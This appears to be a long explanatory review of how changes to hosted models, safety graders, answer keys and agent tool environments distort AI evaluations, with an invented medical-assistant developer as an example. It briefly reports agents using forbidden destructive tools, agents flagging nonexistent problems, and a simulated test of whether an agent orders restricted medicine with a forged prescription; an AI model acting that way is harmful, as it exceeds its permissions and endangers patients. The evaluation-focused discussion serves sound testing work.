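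In tests on altered models, B3IT reached a detection score of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. An adapted version of Model Equality Testing scored 0.61 at the same price and 0.88 at $67. The researchers also checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was Together AI's redirection of the Mistral model, so this study has the kind of confirmation that the earlier one lacked. They found border inputs for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. Leshin and colleagues point out that the developer may have to search again after each change.

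B3IT now cannot run as designed on some models because their APIs don't let users change the temperature. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists temperature as a removed setting in the October 2026 version of its API, and earlier versions reject any value but the default for recent models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer reports a similar error from GPT-5 nano. Log-probability tracking may not be possible either. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic offered no log-probabilities in March 2025.

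Model Equality Testing works at ordinary temperatures and on whatever prompts the developer chooses. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both an old and a new sample. They count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and calculate

*D* = (average match within old) + (average match within new) − 2 × (average match between old and new)

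Suppose two old answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two new ones, but an old and a new answer match at only 17. Then *D* is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17, or 6. If the model had not changed, *D* would be close to zero. A permutation test gives the p-value, as before.

The test can also compare a provider's copy of an open-weight model with the original weights. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave measurably different output from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1, but the method becomes expensive when repeated hourly. In simulations the test detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time, but it is weak against some kinds of quantization. Cai and colleagues found that it detected quantized copies of three smaller models less than 20% of the time.

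Leshin and colleagues' Stability Monitor takes a similar approach with shorter answers. It sends 800 requests for a few tokens each, converts the answers to embeddings, and compares them with an earlier set. In tests, it detected a new model family, a new version, different inference software and quantization at the next hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025, the monitor raised an alarm at almost every check of DeepInfra's copy of the model Kimi K2, but never for the copy hosted by Moonshot, the model's creator. Alarms this frequent show that an endpoint is unstable, but not when something new has happened.

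Rerunning a benchmark regularly is the only one of these methods that directly measures ability, and it costs the most. Daily-Bench, a public project, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day.

For a pinned model that returns log-probabilities, tracking them is the obvious way to detect changes. B3IT suits models that accept temperature 0. For the remaining models, a developer can probably do no better than sample ordinary answers daily or weekly.

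### Pairing a cheap alarm with tests of behaviour

A change alarm cannot tell the health developer whether its assistant has become less safe. For that, the developer needs a small suite of tests with known results, such as this one:

| Group | Prompts | A change for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Known harmful requests | 60 | The model answers one it used to refuse |
| Harmless questions that resemble them | 60 | The model refuses one it used to answer |
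| Requests for a fixed output format | 30 | The developer's software cannot read the output |

The second group is necessary because a model that refuses everything would pass the first. The developer should send the prompts with the same system prompt and settings used for real users' questions. Since answers vary at ordinary temperatures, the developer can send each prompt five times and record the majority result.

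If each answer costs half a cent, one run of 750 answers costs $3.75, and running the suite daily costs about $1,370 a year. Running it monthly and after each alarm costs about $49 a year if there is one alarm. The alarm therefore saves many times what it costs, as long as it does not sound every week.

The developer should compare results prompt by prompt. If seven harmful requests change from refused to answered and none change the other way, McNemar's test, used earlier for relabelled items, gives a 1.6% probability of a split this one-sided if changes in either direction were equally likely. People should also read the changed responses, since software that searches for "I can't help with that" may count a reworded refusal as an answer.

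The monthly run of the suite is necessary even when no alarm goes off. The prompt "x" will probably never trigger a safety filter, so a provider could loosen or remove the filter without changing the log-probabilities of the first token. A change that affects only long answers could also go undetected. But new hardware may set off the alarm without changing any result in the suite. The developer can then record the date, collect a new baseline and continue monitoring.

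If the results get worse, the developer can return to another pinned version, if one is available, or use its own safety classifier to withhold more answers while it adapts its prompts. When the hosted model is a grader, the test suite should also include fixed answers for it to grade. A new version can be far stricter. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that the share of conference papers accepted by AI reviewers fell by more than 50 percentage points between versions of Claude Opus and of Gemini.

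### How long pinned versions last

Pinned versions are also temporary. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. On 30 September 2026 it announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stopped answering requests on 30 November. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and possibly as little as two weeks for previews. Safety or legal concerns can shorten these periods. Some notices are shorter than the six-month rule suggests. On 14 October 2026, for example, OpenAI gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027.

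A provider can also close a model to new users while still serving existing ones. In September 2026 Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, to keep enough capacity for everyone. A research team that had never used them could then not check a published result on Gemini 2.5.

A developer should run its test suite on the replacement model as soon as it receives a retirement notice, while it can still send new prompts to the old model. It should also save the complete answers from every run, not only the scores. If someone later finds a fault in the scoring, as Narayanan and Kapoor did in the scoring of GPT-4's code, the answers can be rescored without access to the old model.

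### The proposal for drift-audit records

A published research result from a hosted model may no longer hold by the time someone tries to reproduce it. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 position paper, proposes that the International Conference on Machine Learning require a drift-audit record from papers whose main claims rely on such models. The record would contain a few tests of behaviour that ought to stay fixed, such as refusals, output format and tool use, along with machine-readable details of the model and settings, and a script for rerunning the tests. The paper predicts that more results would then replicate and that researchers would need less time to find out why others do not.

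Running thirty tests five times each would cost about 75 cents at the price assumed above. The main burden would be the time authors spend writing tests and reviewers spend checking them. A conference that receives thousands of papers would also need to guard against tests so easy that any model passes them, which would make the record a formality.

A more serious objection is that the tests may have little to do with the paper's claim. A model's refusals and output format can stay the same while its ability to solve physics problems changes, or the reverse. Tests drawn from the paper's own experiments would be more informative, though for safety research this could mean publishing prompts that produce harmful answers. Authors could share such prompts only with reviewers and qualified researchers.

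The rerun script would also stop working once the provider retired the model. With 60 days' notice, that could happen between a paper's submission and its presentation. Researchers would also be doing work that providers could do more easily. The position paper partly accepts this objection and argues that providers should publish machine-readable changelogs and give each change in behaviour its own version number. But a conference cannot force them to, and the replies from Lambda and Nebius suggest that some would refuse.

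The conference could start by making the tests optional and requiring the model details and the full set of answers behind each main result. Most authors already have both, and other researchers could still reanalyse the answers after the model is gone.

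## Keeping safety scores comparable when the scoring tool or answer key changes

Suppose the invented developer releases a new version of its assistant only if its scoring tool flags fewer than 5% of test answers as harmful. The old tool flags 4%, but a new tool flags 7% of the same answers, so the release fails even though the assistant is no different. If the developer had also updated the assistant that month, it could not have told which change caused the rise. Researchers had this problem for years with Perspective API, a Google service that many of them used to measure toxic language.

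### What Perspective API did

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017 and has offered it free since. It takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Newspapers used the scores to moderate readers' comments. AI researchers used them to measure how often language models produce toxic text, usually counting text as toxic if it scored above 0.5.

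Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that the scores do not correspond to how severe a comment is or how many people consider it toxic, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions, and told users that it could not announce every update. A text's score could therefore cross 0.5 without anyone outside Jigsaw knowing why.

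### Rescoring the same texts in 2023

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of updates to Perspective, a toxicity-scoring API. RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that its creators had scored with Perspective by 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, the number of toxic openings fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper calls this a 49% reduction, though the counts give 46%. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

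They then examined HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark that covered 37 models at the time. In its toxicity test, each model continues 1,000 of these openings five times, and the main measure is the share of continuations that Perspective scores as toxic. HELM's maintainers added models over several months and kept the earlier scores, so the table mixed results from different versions of Perspective.

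In April 2023 the researchers rescored the stored continuations. The share scored as toxic changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, where 1st is the least toxic, because its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. One Microsoft model dropped two places even though its share stayed at 9.6%. The models' scores were so close together that a small change could move a model many places. Cohere's models, which had the lowest toxicity, stayed in the top ten.

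The updates could distort research papers more than they distorted HELM. Researchers who propose a way to make models less toxic often copy the scores of earlier methods from older papers. One earlier method, UDDIA, had a published score of 0.33 for its worst outputs, but the same outputs scored 0.24 a few months later. A newer method with equally toxic outputs would have seemed better by 0.09 if researchers had scored it in 2023 and compared it with UDDIA's published score.

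### The case for retraining

Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain its model. People invent new slurs and coded insults, and a classifier that never changes will miss them. Even Hartmann and colleagues, who are highly critical of the service, call the retraining warranted. Early versions also had serious faults. In Jigsaw's own tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

The 2023 comparison contains some evidence of improvement. Many of the openings that stopped counting as toxic contained words such as "black", "white" or "sex", and some of the largest drops involved foreign names or technical terms such as "Bitcoin". The largest rises were mostly for texts with slurs. However, Pozzobon and colleagues did not compare the scores with fresh human judgements, so they could not show that the later version was more accurate overall. Some bias also remained after retraining. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara,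 Pierri and colleagues (2025) found that moderators relying on Perspective would act on four times as many tweets in German as in English translations of the same tweets.

Freezing the model would have kept scores comparable, but every later study would have inherited its early faults. The better criticism is that Jigsaw gave users no period in which to score the same texts with the old and new versions. Pozzobon and colleagues ask providers to number their versions and announce every update. Keeping both versions available for a few months would have added to Jigsaw's expenses, but it would have let researchers measure each change themselves.

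### What the closure does to replication

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of research literature and found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective:

| Main use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with other toxicity classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluation of language models | 61 |
| Social science, such as studies of online debate | 50 |
| Filtering of training data | 29 |
| Criticism of the service itself | 18 |

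The split is approximate, because one author assigned the categories and a language model that repeated the task chose the same category about 80% of the time. But in roughly 140 papers, the findings or the training data depended directly on Perspective's scores.

Some developers used Perspective both to filter training data and to test the finished model. Hartmann and colleagues warn that this hides the tool's mistakes. Perspective tends to overestimate the toxicity of African-American English, so the filter removes much of it from the training data. The model then writes less of it and gets a better toxicity score.

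The service ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool as a reason and offers no direct help with moving to another service. After that date, nobody will be able to check a published score by submitting the text again, or to score a new model on the same scale as the old ones.

Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, collected between May and August 2026. Researchers can score the same texts with a successor and compare the results. The archive has no scores for text that models have yet to write. Perspective also has no public version number, so the date on each record is the only indication of which version produced the score. Anyone with a long series of Perspective scores should therefore score a sample of stored outputs with both Perspective and its replacement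 before the end of December.

Users who switch to OpenAI's free moderation service could face the same problem again, because OpenAI offers it only under an alias. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers, which users can keep and run themselves.

### When the grader is a language model

Language models that grade answers change more often than Perspective did, and it is hard to predict whether a new version will give higher or lower marks. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested five changes of version or generation on Brazilian student essays marked out of 1,000, and the average mark shifted each time. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133 points, while moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. The researchers also lost access to Claude Sonnet 4, one of their twelve graders, partway through the study, so it has no results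 for the English essays.

An average score can also stay almost the same while many individual verdicts change. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 difficult prompts. Repeating the test with the same pinned version and settings moved the total by about one point out of 100 but changed the result (win, tie or loss) for 21.2% of prompts. In an earlier test, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the total by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of the results. About half of those changes would probably have happened without the switch. Most of the instability was in near-ties.

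Some grader replacements make little difference. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax model as graders and found no significant change in accuracy in any of nine comparisons. The largest difference was 2.2 percentage points. In *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, scores from three different graders had correlations above 0.96. A developer who only wants to rank models that differ widely in safety can probably change graders without much risk. But two graders can be equally accurate and make different mistakes, so a developer who counts harmful answers against a fixed limit cannot assume the same.

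Editing the grading prompt can change safety scores as much as replacing the grader. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve grading prompts with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each prompt to judge the same set of answers to 400 requests from HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. The share of answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, depending on the prompt, but only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1.

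Much of this variation came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points. It varied by no more than 5.4 points in any other category, including cybercrime and chemical or biological weapons. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment does not show which prompt was most accurate.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded a safety policy, and three annotators confirmed that its meaning hadn't changed. Moving the exceptions to the front changed verdicts up to 9.1 percentage points more often than rerunning the original policy did. With a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, it changed them no more often than a rerun. When the researchers made the policy more lenient, 32–71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe.

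Graders respond to how strict a policy sounds, but they may not adopt an unfamiliar definition of harm. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 graders and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the definition conflicted with how they already judged safety. Developers cannot count on a carefully worded prompt to make a new grader apply the old standard. They should give each edited prompt a version number and compare it with the previous version, as they would for a new model.

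### Answer keys that go out of date

The SelfAware benchmark, published in 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that answers "India" loses a mark. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for such cases in five popular tests of factual knowledge. They used a language model to pick out questions whose answers can change, and software to search Wikipedia and the web for the current answers. They then put the questions to eight models from 2023 and 2024 and calculated three measures:

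| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset Drift Score | Questions where the key differs from the current answer | 24–64%, depending on the benchmark |
| Evaluation Misleading Rate | Questions where a model gives the current answer and the key marks it wrong | About 8–24%, depending on the model and benchmark |
| Temporal Alignment Gap | A model's accuracy against current facts, minus its accuracy against the key | Positive in 70% of cases |

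The percentages cover only questions whose answers can change, so the effect on a whole benchmark is smaller.

The measured drift rates are also probably too high, because the software made mistakes. Annotators reviewed 105 of its answers and judged that 89.5% matched the evidence it had found. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.6), and they did not check whether the evidence itself was right. If 10.5% of the "current" answers were wrong and all of those wrong answers contradicted the answer key, a measured drift of 24% would mean a true drift of about 15%.

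The 64% figure for BoolQ is especially doubtful. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, so even random answers would contradict the key only about half the time. Ageing alone is unlikely to have reversed nearly two-thirds of the answers. The software may have searched for answers incorrectly or compared them incorrectly.

The misleading rates may also be too high for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. Both models helped the software find the "current" answers, so in some cases they may have repeated their own mistakes. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four benchmarks and Qwen2.5-14B on the fifth, which Jiang and colleagues suggest is because newer models know more current facts.

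Putting a date in a question, such as "Which country had the most people in May 2023?", can keep its answer from going out of date. But users of a health assistant need the current answer. If the maximum dose of a drug falls from eight tablets to six, the developer needs both the old answer key and the corrected one. It should use the new key to choose between two models today. To see whether accuracy has improved since last year, it should score last year's answers against the old key, because "eight tablets" was correct at the time.

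### A worked bridging study

A bridging study scores the same items with the old and the new tool to find out how their scores relate. Suppose the invented developer draws 500 stored answers at random and runs both tools on them:

| | New tool flags | New tool passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool flags | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Old tool passes | 18 | 462 | 480 |
| Total | 35 | 465 | 500 |

The tools agree on 479 of the 500 answers, or 96%, mostly because both pass nearly everything. Of the 38 answers that at least one tool flagged, they agree on only 17.

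McNemar's exact test, used earlier for relabelled items, gives the probability that two equally strict tools would split their 21 disagreements at least as unevenly as 18 to 3:

*p* = 2 × [C(21, 0) + C(21, 1) + C(21, 2) + C(21, 3)] / 2²¹ = 2 × 1,562 / 2,097,152 ≈ 0.0015

The new tool is almost certainly stricter on answers like these. Its flag rate is 3 percentage points higher, with a 95% margin of error of about ±1.8 points. The evidence would have been much weaker (*p* of about 0.04) if the developer had compared two separate samples of 500, with 20 flags in one and 35 in the other.

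The test does not show which tool is right, so a clinician should read the 21 disputed answers without knowing which tool flagged them. If most of the 18 new flags are justified, the old tool was missing harm and the assistant was less safe than it seemed. The clinician should also read some of the answers that both tools passed, since both may miss the same kinds of harm.

The developer should also run each tool twice. If the old tool changes eight verdicts on a second run, some of the 21 disagreements between the tools are probably random variation. Random variation would not usually produce a split as uneven as 18 to 3, but it is a reason to rely less on any single verdict.

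As with relabelled items, the sample must include answers that the old tool passed. If it included only the 20 answers the old tool flagged, the new tool would remove three flags and add none, so it would wrongly look more lenient.

### Why no single correction factor follows

The new tool flags 35 answers and the old tool flags 20, a ratio of 1.75. With so few flags, the true ratio for answers like these could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.5, so a developer that multiplies all its old rates by 1.75 could overcorrect or undercorrect them.

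The ratio also depends on how many harmful answers there are. In the example, the new tool flags 85% of the answers that the old one flagged (17 of 20) and 3.75% of those it passed (18 of 480). If these two rates stay the same, the ratio changes as follows:

| Flagged by the old tool | Expected from the new tool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6% | 4.6 |
| 4% | 7.0% | 1.75 |
| 20% | 20.0% | 1.0 |

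For a version of the assistant that gave many harmful answers, multiplying by 1.75 would turn 20% into 35%, even though the new tool would have flagged about 20%. The two rates may also change over time. If most of the new flags concern doses, they will be less common in a month with few questions about medicines.

Real graders differ in similarly uneven ways. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of research proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and the strongest third 0.43 standard deviations higher. Adding the same amount to every score could not correct both groups. The best straight-line conversion explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

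Correcting an average score is easier than correcting pass or fail decisions. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that 100 human-marked essays were enough to correct the false 133-point drop between the two Sonnet versions, usually to within 13 points. But with a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheaper graders wrongly failed 56% of all essays. A correction based on 100 essays cut this to 10% but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%.

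### Rescoring the archive or starting a new series

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* proposes that developers test a new grader with about 200 grading calls on anchor items before using it. If scores have shifted but the order of the items is largely intact, the developer can adjust the scores. If the order has changed, the developer should rescore old items or keep the old grader. If more than half of the items get the same score, the developer should not use the new grader. Reading the grader's explanations may not reveal this last problem. Mistral-Small 3.2, the grader mentioned earlier, gave nearly all proposals the same score but still wrote specific reasons for each one.

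A small test can underestimate how much a new scoring model disagrees with the old one. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two models put 12.5% of the 48 anchor items on opposite sides of the cut-off, but 33% of the items in a larger set. Adjusting the scores reduced disagreement on the larger set to 19%.

If the developer has kept the full text of past test answers, rescoring them is usually the best choice for a safety score based on flagged answers. At 2,000 answers a month, a year's archive holds 24,000 and would cost $120 to rescore at half a cent each. If the archive is much larger, a random sample of 500 answers from each month will show the trend. The developer should keep the old scores next to the new ones, with the tool's version and the date.

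Rescoring only some of the results would recreate HELM's problem. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that maintainers who keep adding models to a benchmark also keep a control set of texts and rescore it with each addition. If the control scores change, the maintainers should rescore every model. If they cannot rescore one, they should mark its result as outdated or remove it.

Sometimes the developer has to start a new series, for example because it did not save the old answers or the old tool closed before anyone could run both tools together. It also needs a new series if the new tool measures something else. A polite answer that recommends a fatal dose is not toxic in Perspective's sense, so toxicity and medical-harm scores do not belong on the same line of a chart. The chart should show a clear break, with both tools' results for any months when they overlapped.

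The developer also needs to set a new release limit. It chose 5% for the old tool, and multiplying that by 1.75 would give a limit of 8.75% with no safety reason behind it. Clinicians should read a sample of what the new tool flags and passes, and the developer can then decide how much of that harm to accept.

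## Checking the tools and test environments that AI agents use

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine, a database, a place to run code, or a booking service. The agent reads a description of each tool, sends a request in the required format, and uses the reply to decide what to do next. Other companies run many of these tools and can change them without notice, just as providers can change hosted models.

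### Three ways a tool can change

Suppose the invented health assistant becomes an agent that looks up a child's weight in a clinic's record service and recommends 15 mg of a medicine per kilogram. For a child who weighs 20 kg, the service returns "weight: 20" and the agent recommends 300 mg.

If the service changes the request format it accepts, the agent's call may fail with an error. The child then gets no dose recommendation, but the developer can see the failure in the logs.

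If the service instead switches from kilograms to pounds and keeps the field's name, it returns "weight: 44" for the same 20 kg child. The agent then recommends 660 mg, more than twice the correct dose. No error message appears, and a check for impossible values would pass because 44 kg is a normal weight for an older child. This kind of change is the most dangerous because it makes every dose wrong while the system appears to work.

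The results can also get worse while their format and meaning stay the same. For example, clinics might update children's weights less often, so that more of them are out of date. This affects only some children, much as outdated documents in a retrieval corpus affect only some queries.

Agents often fail to notice when a tool returns a wrong value. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and made one tool call go wrong in most trials. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. If false alarms were equally common in the wrong-value trials, agents recognised only about 44% of the wrong values. Telling two of the models to check every result made no difference.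 The six models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and today's strongest models may do better.

### How agents cope with changed tools

Small changes in format do little harm if the agent can read the new description. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 300 dialogues. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points when they added outdated examples to the descriptions, by 0.7 when they renamed parameters, and by 4.7 when they added a tool that the model could confuse with the right one. With all the changes together, the model failed 22 tasks it had solved before. A simple format check would have caught the faulty call in 20 of them.

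*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses on longer tasks. The researchers used 123 tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. A language model altered the servers over five rounds, imitating changes the researchers had seen in real ones. GPT-5.4's average score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell by only 0.38.

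These losses probably come from a mismatch between the tasks and the tools, although the researchers interpret them as a failure to adapt. The agents read the current tool descriptions at the start of each task and had no old habits to unlearn. The researchers had also judged the tasks solvable with the original tools, so most changes were likely to lower the scores. In a separate test with real servers, agents scored 4–12% lower with *older* versions than with current ones. A developer would still notice the effect, because prompts and tests written for one version of a tool may work less well with another.

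Real tools change often. When Liu and colleagues tested remote servers weekly for three months, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) repeated recorded calls to 113 servers. Of the 938 calls they could classify, 33% returned the same result as before, 67% succeeded with a different result, and 0.4% failed because the interface had changed or the data had disappeared. Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons, so the share of broken calls could be as high as 26%. Many of the different results were probably correct, since a search for recent laws should return new ones. But a switch from kilograms to pounds would be hard to spot among so many ordinary updates.

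### Web tasks that expire

Tests of web agents often use live websites, which change after researchers write the tasks. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark. They found that 47% were no longer possible or had an outdated sequence of steps stored as the correct solution.

WebVoyager, another popular benchmark, has 643 tasks. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 75 of them contain fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in January 2024. *RMSWeb* (2026) moved dates forward where possible and dropped 55 tasks, leaving 588. *Back to Basics* (2026) kept 536, leaving out outdated tasks and those that no agent could complete from the researchers' network. If the dropped tasks counted as failures, an agent that solved 90% of the 588 tasks would score 82% on the full set, and one that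 solved 90% of the 536 would score 75%.

Akkil and colleagues revised the benchmark. OpenAI's Operator agent succeeded 68.6% of the time on the revised version, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported for the original. Expired tasks can explain only part of this gap, because the revision also replaced easy questions and required agents to stay on a named website.

OSWorld tests AI agents on desktop software. XLANG, the group that maintains it, addressed more than 300 issues, including some caused by changed websites. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks have serious errors, and warns that edits to the benchmark may explain some differences between reported scores. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor, which uses 31 self-hosted websites, according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page.

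### Fixed collections for search

BrowseComp tests agents on questions that take many web searches to answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) argues that live search services make such tests unfair, because the services change and researchers cannot see how they work. A higher score may reflect a better model or a better search engine. BrowseComp-Plus therefore replaces live search with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents for 830 questions, according to *CORE* (2026). Some of the documents contain evidence the agent needs, and others are meant to mislead it. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) uses much larger fixed collections, including pages from a 2022 web crawl.

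A fixed collection keeps the search results from changing but does not show how much earlier changes affected scores. A collection built around 830 questions is also far smaller than the web, so it is a better test of how well an agent uses search results than of how well the agent would perform on live searches.

### Coding tasks and changed packages

In a typical coding test, an agent repairs a program and the evaluator runs tests on the result. Most programs depend on software packages that other people maintain. If the test environment installs the newest version of a package, an update can make the tests fail no matter what the agent writes.

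There seems to be no published count of how many benchmark tasks have broken this way. The closest evidence is a collection of 571 package updates that broke software projects. *Byam* (2025) uses it to test automatic repairs. In 43% of these cases, the program no longer compiled. The collection includes only updates that caused a failure, so it does not show how common such failures are.

Package updates can also change a program's results without causing an error. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a newer Python version that adds decimal numbers more accurately, so its totals no longer match those in a company's ledger.

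### How a broken tool distorts a safety test

A broken tool can make an agent look unable or unwilling to cause harm. The invented developer uses a simulated pharmacy to test whether its agent will order a restricted medicine with a forged prescription. By September, a format change makes the ordering tool reject 40% of orders.

| Result of 100 trials | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refuses | 50 | 50 |
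| Agent tries to order, and the tool works | 50 | 30 |
| Agent tries to order, and the tool fails | 0 | 20 |

A grader that counts only completed orders would report a drop from 50% to 30%, and the developer might attribute the drop to its latest safety training. Excluding the 20 tool failures would still give only 37.5% (30 of 80), because the tool can fail only when the agent tries to order, so every excluded trial includes an attempt. Counting attempts gives the correct answer, 50% in both months. To find out whether the agent can complete the orders, the developer should repair the tool and rerun the trials.

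If the record service switches from kilograms to pounds and the agent still reads the weights as kilograms, it will recommend overdoses, and the model may seem to have become less reliable.

Weak agents can also look safer than they are, because they may avoid destructive tools simply by getting little done. In *DynamicMCPBench*, agents used a forbidden destructive tool in only 0.9% of the 8,496 runs where one was available, and the rate was low even for the weakest models. But 32% of all unmet task requirements involved a tool that the agent never reached.

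### Five checks, in order

The easiest check is a scheduled call with a known answer. A developer can create a record for a test patient who weighs 20 kg and request it every hour. If the service returns 44, the units have probably changed to pounds. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated stored calls to 59 real tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different responses without a change in version number, three of them after a reinstall.

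Stored calls detect a change only if it affects their answers. In another *ProbeID* experiment, a check with 32 stored calls accepted altered versions of eight tools only 0.6% of the time. It always accepted altered versions of two other tools, because none of the calls involved the behaviour that had changed.

The developer should therefore choose test calls that check meaning as well as format. A format check can confirm that a temperature is a number, but not that it is in Celsius. A test record of −40 degrees would not reveal the unit, because −40 is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Release notes are a good source of test cases. *Accepted but Wrong* examined repairs to programs after updates to Python and two other widely used systems. Tests with typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs, and adding one unusual input based on the release notes cut this to 6.5%. The extra input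 was less effective on programs that GPT-5.6-luna wrote from scratch, where it cut the share of wrong programs accepted from 71% to 48%.

Not every change should trigger an alarm. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) distinguishes changes that violate an assumption the agent relies on from changes that only alter some text or a value. For example, a new field for a patient's middle name would not affect the dose.

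The next step is to store a copy of the whole test environment. A list of version numbers is not enough, because old software may depend on other software that no longer works. Liu and colleagues had this problem when they tried to use old versions of tool servers. Saving a container image, a file that holds a program and the packages it needs, is safer. For outside services, the developer can record replies and play them back during tests.

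*DynamicMCPBench* uses recorded replies and returns an error when a call has no matching recording, so an agent that finds a new route to its goal fails. In a safety test, the same error could make an agent appear safe when it had found an unexpected way to cause harm. Someone should read the transcript whenever a harmful attempt ends in a missing recording.

Before each evaluation, the developer should run a reference solution, a stored set of steps known to complete the task. For each coding task, *DepRepair* (2026) requires that the original program fail and the human developer's repair pass. *Update from Hell* (2026) also confirms that each task needs both the package update and a change to the program. Kamiński and colleagues found that 104 of their 750 tasks did not consistently pass when run with the reference solutions. Dropping these tasks raised every model's score by about six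 percentage points without changing the models' ranking.

For the forged prescription, the reference solution would be a script that places the order in the simulated pharmacy. If the script fails, the agent's failure to place the order is not evidence that the agent is safe.

The developer should count tool failures and model failures separately. In *WebFovea* (2026), a web agent correctly answered about 55 of 100 live tasks in its best runs. In 13 tasks the reference answer was outdated or used a different definition, and in 16 the website was unreachable. Excluding these tasks would raise the success rate to roughly 77%, although some tasks may belong to more than one group.

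Deciding whether the model or the environment caused a tool failure takes some judgement. *Taxi* (2026) analysed four agents reviewing the same 2,737 software warnings. Claude Sonnet 4.5's tool failures were mostly empty searches, while those of the two Gemini models were mostly files over the size limit or missing paths. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 also sent hundreds of malformed calls. A malformed call is usually caused by the model, but a size limit is part of the environment, and an empty search could be due to either.

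### Frozen or live environments

A frozen environment lets a developer compare this month's agent with last year's under the same conditions. The results still vary because agents behave differently from run to run, so the developer has to repeat each task several times. In Kraishan's experiment, two runs of the same model on the same task, with no added fault, ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

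Live environments include difficulties that simulations often lack, such as the complicated date pickers, endless scrolling and pop-up banners that Akkil and colleagues mention. But *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that uncontrolled updates make live results harder to reproduce, and that websites' bot defences interfere with the tests. A frozen website, though, goes out of date like any other frozen input.

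A frozen, isolated environment is better for safety tests that prompt an agent to cause harm, because a successful attempt on a live service could hurt someone. Kamiński and colleagues require isolation for any tool that can change data, even in ordinary tests.

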